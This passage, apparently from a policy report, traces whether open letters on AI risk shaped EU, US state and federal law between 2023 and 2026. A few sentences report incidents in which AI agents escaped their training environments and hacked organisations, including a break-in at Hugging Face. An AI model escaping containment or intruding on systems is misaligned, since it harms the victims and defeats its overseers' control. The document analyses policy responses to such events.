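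The pause letter also has a documented link to the idea of a summit. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) working on the AI Act called for a global meeting on AI. They cited the letter and shared some of its concerns, but rejected its more alarmist claims. Britain later held a summit, though nobody has shown that Sunak got the idea from the MEPs. On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction".

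Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, according to Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. This was the clearest borrowing of a letter's language. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 Commission document had not listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, so the statement changed at least what the Commission's president said.

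Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives used distant dangers to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, which threatened their profits. He points out that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later. One speech cannot show that officials then spent less time on discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign of such a trade-off, but they covered only the public.

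The pause letter brought its proposal before US senators at a hearing on 16 May 2023, but Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, rejected a pause because the rest of the world would not wait for America. Asked about the letter, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and that "the frame of the letter is wrong". In July Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement. They were obvious witnesses even without it, so their invitations are weak evidence of its influence.

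### Governments in 2026

Members of Congress responded to the pacing letter within days. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it on 4 August in a press release, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He began with the security incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, and concluded that America needed "clear, mandatory rules of the road" for AI, which the signatories had not requested. This suggests that the incidents were his reason for acting and that the letter gave him something respectable to endorse. Bernie Sanders also cited the signatories to support his own demand for a pause.

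Some members of Congress were also paying attention earlier. By mid-May 2026 a bipartisan group of 32 House members had written to the White House urging immediate action on AI models that find software weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them (Axios' *AI+ Government*). That was more than two months before the break-in at Hugging Face became public or the employees published their letter. Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to "a summer of extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities", which is a third possible cause.

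Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July that he had made the same request directly to the White House, discussing the need to slow AI development with officials there. Axios reports that those talks included building the tools to pace AI, so that the government would have the option later. As in Britain in 2023, the government received the same message through a public list of names and a private conversation at about the same time, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. OpenAI's disclosure and the letter were a week apart, so a daily count of what members of Congress said about AI could at least be tested separately for a change at 21 July and at 28 July.

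President Trump paid more attention later, and his position shifted back and forth. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The task force's name suggests that the warning side's vocabulary had reached the president. The timing does not show what prompted the announcement, which came almost ten weeks after the pacing letter and a month before midterm elections in which AI was a prominent issue.

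In China, an essay that November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The first concern matches the summer's break-ins, and the second the pacing letter's fear of AI that improves itself. But Chinese researchers had been raising both for years, and some had signed the red-lines call. The essay therefore suggests that Chinese officials took the subject seriously, but it is weaker evidence that a letter by American employees had persuaded them.

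### The benefit letters

There is much less evidence that the benefit letters drew attention. Researchers who studied press coverage did not look for them, and pollsters who asked about a pause or extinction did not ask the same people about the letters from BCS, Mozilla or SV Angel. The open-weights letter of 2026 is the exception, partly because it and the rival pacing letter each brought the other some coverage. The Next Web introduced the pacing letter as coming "days after the same labs championed openness", and Axios reported on the summer's statements together as a war of manifestos.

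The benefit side may not have needed to win over the public in 2023. In Elsey and Moss's April poll, taken before any of the benefit letters, 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth University had found two months earlier that only 9% expected more good, but it offered fewer answers and described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". The wording of the question probably explains more of that gap than any change in opinion. Several benefit letters had appeared by the time Jones's survey recorded a fall in support in 2025, but there is no sign that they slowed the fall.

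A company that wants to avoid a new rule may gain nothing from publicity. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that organised interests have more say over policy than voters do when the public ranks an issue low. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. By that reasoning, the industry was well placed without any letters, and a warning that raised public interest would weaken its position.

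The meetings of May 2023 fit this picture. The heads of the leading AI companies were at the White House on 4 May, and three of them were in Downing Street on 24 May. Both invitations came before the first benefit letter. In Xian and colleagues' data, the week after the White House meeting was the one that stood out for coverage of regulation. Most of the professors who signed the warning letters had no such access, and an open letter was one of the few ways they could reach a prime minister. A count of headlines would therefore underestimate the companies' influence on officials, which is easier to trace in their calendars and in lobbying registers.

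## Did the letters change any laws?

Process tracing works better for laws than for headlines because legislators date their drafts. In this section, an effect is clear if lawmakers changed a text as a letter asked and a document connects the two. It is partial if the text changed in the requested direction and the letter plausibly helped, but other causes could have produced the same change. There is no traceable effect if the clause is older than the letter, the text did not change in that direction, or nothing connects the change to the letter.

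### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The pause letter of March 2023 asked labs to stop training the strongest models and asked governments to build up oversight. The EU was already two years into writing its AI Act. The European Commission's original draft contained almost nothing on general-purpose AI, and it mentioned chatbots only to give them "minimum transparency obligations" (Meyer, 2023, *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*). In late 2022 the Council, where national governments sit, added rules for general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses.

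The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, presented their own version of the rules on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. It would have required developers to let outside auditors check a system's performance, predictability and safety, to document the risks they could not reduce, and to look for bias in their training data.

After the letter, the European Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium, as Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April. Four days later, twelve of them answered the letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They agreed that powerful AI needed "significant political attention" and promised a set of rules in the AI Act "specifically tailored to foundation models".

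Parliament kept that promise in June, but the definitions suggest that the pause letter did not lead to the law. The negotiators had written the core of the rules before the letter existed. The March proposal defined a general-purpose system as one "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output" that people could adapt to many tasks. Parliament's later definition of a foundation model, quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, is nearly the same, except that "system" has become "model" and the tasks have become "distinctive".

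The twelve members also cited the public's sudden access to powerful AI as a reason to act. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT and similar products led members to rethink their plans and postpone a committee vote due on 26 April. The pause letter gave the twelve an occasion to announce rules they were already writing, but it had no traceable effect on the text of those rules.

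### The executives' letter and the final Act

The European Parliament's June text put duties on every foundation model, whatever its use. In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* of 30 June, European executives asked lawmakers for broad principles and an expert body instead. The signatories included Mistral's three founders and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company.

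In November the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their joint paper as supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that there would be no sanctions at first. The three governments wanted looser rules than the executives, who had written that safety testing and labelling "must be enforced".

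On 28 November Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other governments a compromise. That document, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described the new rules as containing "only very limited obligations", with codes of practice as a way to comply. All general-purpose models would need documentation and a summary of their training data. Only models with "systemic risk" would have heavier duties, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents.

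| Text | Models covered | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Detailed, in the law | Fines |
| Executives' request, June 2023 | No special category | Broad principles | Expert body |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models | Codes of conduct | No sanctions at first |
| Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁶ training operations | Limited, with codes of practice | New AI Office |
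| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Limited, with codes of practice | AI Office and fines |

The figures in the last two rows are the number of calculations used to train a model. The final threshold is a tenth of Spain's, so the heavier duties apply to more models. The text therefore moved away from what the executives wanted during the last days of negotiation.

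The final Act is still closer to the executives' request than Parliament's version was. The letter may have helped, but the companies had more direct ways of persuading governments. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, and how industry lobbied in public and in private. Mistral's founders had signed the letter, so the letter's arguments and the French government's may have come from the same people. The letter can't be credited with the central AI Office, because Parliament had proposed one before the executives asked for an expert body.

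### Stopping the clock on the AI Act

In July 2025 the "stop the clock" signatories asked for two more years before the AI Act's main duties applied. The Commission refused the next day. But on 19 November it proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The duties would start once technical standards and guidance were ready, and by fixed dates at the latest.

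MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* reports that Parliament's leading members on the file, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, wanted fixed dates for the AI Act's duties. The Commission would then have no discretion to bring the duties forward. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments agreed on fixed dates in May 2026.

| Duties | Date in the 2024 Act | Date the letter asked for | Date after the Omnibus |
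|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Not specified | August 2028 |

The executives got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for high-risk uses, and no delay for general-purpose models. The timing suggests the letter had some effect, since the Commission changed its mind after it was published. But Poland had proposed a delay a month before the letter, and the Commission's stated reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadline. Some delay was predictable from the missing standards alone. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's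 programme, called in September 2025 for a pause on the high-risk rules. The US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital laws. The letter was only part of the cause, and the companies' wider campaign probably mattered more.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophe. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 also required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and it created a state agency to oversee them. Supporters and opponents wrote letters about the bill that summer, most of them addressed to one person or committee with a decision to make on it.

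Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill in August. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Startup founders, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and eight of California's members of Congress wrote against it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup Andreessen Horowitz had backed, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models, discourage open release and deprive academic researchers of models to study.

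The letter with the clearest effect came from Anthropic, which in July asked a state Assembly committee to amend the bill. Anthropic wanted the proposed agency removed and companies penalised after a disaster, instead of the state policing their precautions beforehand. In August the committee dropped the agency and largely prevented the attorney general from suing before harm occurred. It also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

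Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The founders had complained of almost the opposite, that the bill reached too far. Newsom also took no account of how legislators had repeatedly narrowed the bill in response to companies. But he shared the opponents' concern for innovation, and the same day he named Li as one of three experts who would help California design better rules.

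Li's appointment shows that Newsom valued her judgement, but not that her article persuaded him. She was already a prominent adviser when she wrote it, and Newsom also faced pressure from his own party and the state's largest industry. The letters against the bill therefore had a partial effect. The letters for it had no traceable effect, because the governor did the opposite of what their signatories asked. Anthropic's letter clearly changed the bill's text, though the bill never became law.

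### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The expert group that Li co-led published its report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener added measures like these to a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after insisting on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

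| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
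| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators dropped most of the provisions that would have let a state stop a release. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to say how they handle catastrophic risk and to do what they say. But it sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company that follows a weak plan would comply.

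In June, an industry group whose members included Meta and IBM had written to legislators that the RAISE Act was unworkable. In December, more than 150 parents had urged Hochul to sign it without changes. The final terms were closer to what the industry wanted. Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California, which the companies also wanted, so their letter had a partial effect. The parents' letter had no traceable effect on the terms.

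The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 had a partial effect on the law. The AI company employees who signed it asked their employers for four commitments, including an anonymous way to report dangers and a promise not to retaliate. SB 53 puts versions of those two commitments into law for the largest developers. The signatories did not introduce the idea, because SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections when California's Senate passed it two weeks before the letter. But they did supply first-hand testimony that existing law left them exposed.

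Neither of the 2023 warning letters had a traceable effect on these state laws. The extinction statement's organiser did co-sponsor SB 1047 through its political arm, but it influenced the bill by drafting and lobbying for it, a year after collecting the signatures.

### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State officials sent a series of letters asking Congress to remove the clause. Forty attorneys general wrote on 16 May, six days before the House passed the bill, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states wrote in early June. On 27 June seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, both Republicans.

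By then the Senate had changed the clause so that states enforcing AI laws would lose access to certain broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses, but she withdrew a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause.

The result was exactly what the officials had requested, and the letters show that the opposition reached well beyond Democrats. But Blackburn attributed her decision to the need to protect children, creators and conservatives from technology companies, not to the letters. Some Republican senators had opposed the ban before the governors wrote, and child safety groups and conservative activists were lobbying too. A lopsided vote is also a poor measure of persuasion, because senators who have lost often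 join the winning side. The letters had a partial effect, and the evidence for it is better than in most such cases.

That autumn, supporters of a ban tried again to pass one, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose it, and the attempt failed. In December President Trump instead signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Members of Congress then began writing preemption into bills that would also create federal AI rules.

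| Date | Text | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Power to enforce most AI laws, for ten years |
| June 2025 | Senate version | Some broadband money, if they enforced such laws |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | Power to regulate the development of models, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Power to impose new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI |
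| November 2026 | Outline by one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors | Only laws weaker than the federal rules |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft of June 2026 would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53, so some of its wording came from the state laws it would have overridden. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling, which would prevent states from passing stricter laws.

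On 16 September twenty organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate's leaders for federal minimum rules that states could exceed. They also asked for safety standards that the government would set and enforce, and for compulsory independent audits. Two months later the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a new outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Trahan had not yet published the bill's text.

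The outline gives the coalition what it asked for on this point, but the organisations had written to the Senate, and Trahan sits in the House. Carson's group had been advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state since June. Democrats had also won the House two weeks before the outline came out, so they no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. The letter had at most a partial effect, and only on an outline.

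### The federal bills of 2026

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, five days before AI company employees published the pacing letter. The timing makes it easy to credit the letter for the bill, or to assume that the two belonged to one campaign or that both followed from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

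The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and fifteen before the pacing letter. The incident OpenAI disclosed therefore did not produce the text, though it may have hastened the bill's introduction and certainly gave the sponsors an example. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu warning that AI systems can "go rogue".

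The idea of an off-switch is also older than the bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the Pro-Human declaration called for off-switches in March 2026. The declaration could have influenced the later bill, but no document connects them.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to shut such systems down. The department could order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system, and a company that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

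The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A bill written in response to the break-in would probably have covered it.

The bill's power to slow a system is also narrower than what the pacing signatories wanted. It would let a department order one company to restrict one dangerous model, while the signatories wanted tools for slowing all frontier AI development across rival companies and countries. The pacing letter had no traceable effect on the bill.

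The FRONTIER Act, another bill from 23 July, also predates the letter. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill, sponsored by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require transparency reports and audits from frontier developers and allow emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), those orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on such grounds. Lieu's bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security, so Congress could not pass both bills unchanged.

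The Senate's drafts are harder to trace because the main one is unpublished. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating it with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that aides described a duty on developers to design products to prevent catastrophe, a government power to block unsafe releases, and an override of state laws. The pacing letter may have affected these talks, which continued for weeks after it. But the talks built on a bill the senators had advanced in the previous Congress, and the reported terms cover releases, while the signatories were concerned with the pace of development.

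Other senators introduced or announced their own measures:

- Bernie Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence, which is close to what the signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement requested.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models. Their U.S. Senate bill defines "loss-of-control" scenarios and "scheming behavior", and developers would have to take part in the tests.
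- John Kennedy wants companies to build shutdown mechanisms that they, not the government, control.

Sanders's bill would make law a demand that many people thought too vague to enact. It had no vote scheduled in September, when *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited an Associated Press survey of Congress in which members of both parties expected nothing to pass. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably after them.

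The obstacles were political, and better letters would not have removed them. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump opposed new restrictions. Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about state laws, so even members who wanted federal rules could not agree on what to concede to get them.

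Some legislators concluded that law would be too slow. On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked the labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their wording closely follows the pacing letter's title, and they endorse its central idea, but they propose no bill, although each of them could introduce one. The pacing letter thus visibly influenced lawmakers' language without changing any law.

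Supporters of regulation seem better placed in the House after the November elections. Democrats elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, and he will start when they take control in January 2027. He wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill before then, but it was still in committee at the end of November. If it doesn't pass by early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu is also drafting a broader bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, auditing and disclosure. A new law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

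### Biden's order and Trump's reversal

The 2023 pause letter asked governments to track powerful AI systems and large stocks of computing power. The closest federal measure was Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about very large computing clusters. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and a successor can cancel it.

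The resemblance is close, but researchers and think tanks had proposed such monitoring before the letter, and the White House had been negotiating voluntary safety promises with the companies since the spring. The order also did not limit training, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The letter had no traceable effect on the order, although it may have made the reporting rule easier to defend.

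### The red-lines deadline

The red-lines call asked governments to reach an international agreement, with enforcement already working, by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, they have not concluded one. Even a treaty signed in December would need ratification before anyone could enforce it.

The closest developments are older than the call or much weaker than what it asked for. The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban but does not impose one. In August 2025, a month before the call, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel and the dialogue can discuss red lines but cannot enforce them.

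The campaign had no traceable effect on international law by its own deadline, but its organisers may have persuaded governments to support talks that will produce an agreement later.

### Requests and results

| Letter | Request | Result | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Pause on training and stronger oversight | No pause; Parliament had already drafted its model rules | None |
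| European executives, 2023 | Broad principles instead of detailed duties | Lighter duties and codes of practice, but in binding law | Partial |
| Anthropic on SB 1047, 2024 | Specific amendments | Legislators adopted several; the governor vetoed the bill | Clear |
| Supporters of SB 1047, 2024 | Signature | Veto | None |
| Opponents of SB 1047, 2024 | Withdrawal or veto | Veto, for mostly different stated reasons | Partial |
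| Right to Warn, 2024 | Four commitments, including anonymous reporting and no retaliation | Versions of those two in SB 53 | Partial |
| State officials, 2025 | Removal of the ban on state AI laws | Senate struck it, 99 to 1 | Partial |
| "Stop the clock", 2025 | Two-year delay | 16 months for high-risk uses, none for general-purpose models | Partial |
| Industry on the RAISE Act, 2025 | Rejection of an "unworkable" bill | Signed with weaker terms | Partial |
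| Parents on the RAISE Act, 2025 | Signature without changes | Signed with changes | None |
| Red lines, 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 | No agreement | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibition | A bill without a vote | None |
| Pacing letter, 2026 | US support for tools to slow development | No law | None |
| Coalition letter, September 2026 | Binding standards, audits and a federal floor | No law; one sponsor's outline includes a floor | Partial |

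Every letter with at least a partial effect concerned a law or bill, except *Right to Warn*, which asked companies for four commitments. One reason is that a letter's effect on a pending bill is easier to trace. Researchers can compare the bill's text before and after the letter, list the few people who could have changed it, and look for their explanations. For example, Anthropic asked a named committee to remove an agency from a bill, the committee removed it within weeks, and the bill's author said why. If the committee had kept the agency, it would have been clear that the request had failed.

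A general appeal cannot fail in that way. SV Angel's letter asked everyone to build AI that improves people's lives, which is compatible with almost any law. The extinction statement said mitigating the risk of extinction should be a "global priority" but named no measure. A researcher could connect it equally well with SB 1047, the AI Act or Biden's order, which weakens the evidence that it influenced any one of them.

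A letter whose effects are easier to trace isn't necessarily more powerful. People who write about a bill already under consideration benefit from the work of everyone who brought it that far, and companies often write only after their lobbyists have found a receptive official. The 2023 warnings could have made legislators more willing to introduce safety bills, even if none of the letters' wording appears in them. Testing this would mean asking the sponsors when they first considered a bill and what persuaded them, then checking their answers against emails and drafts from the time.
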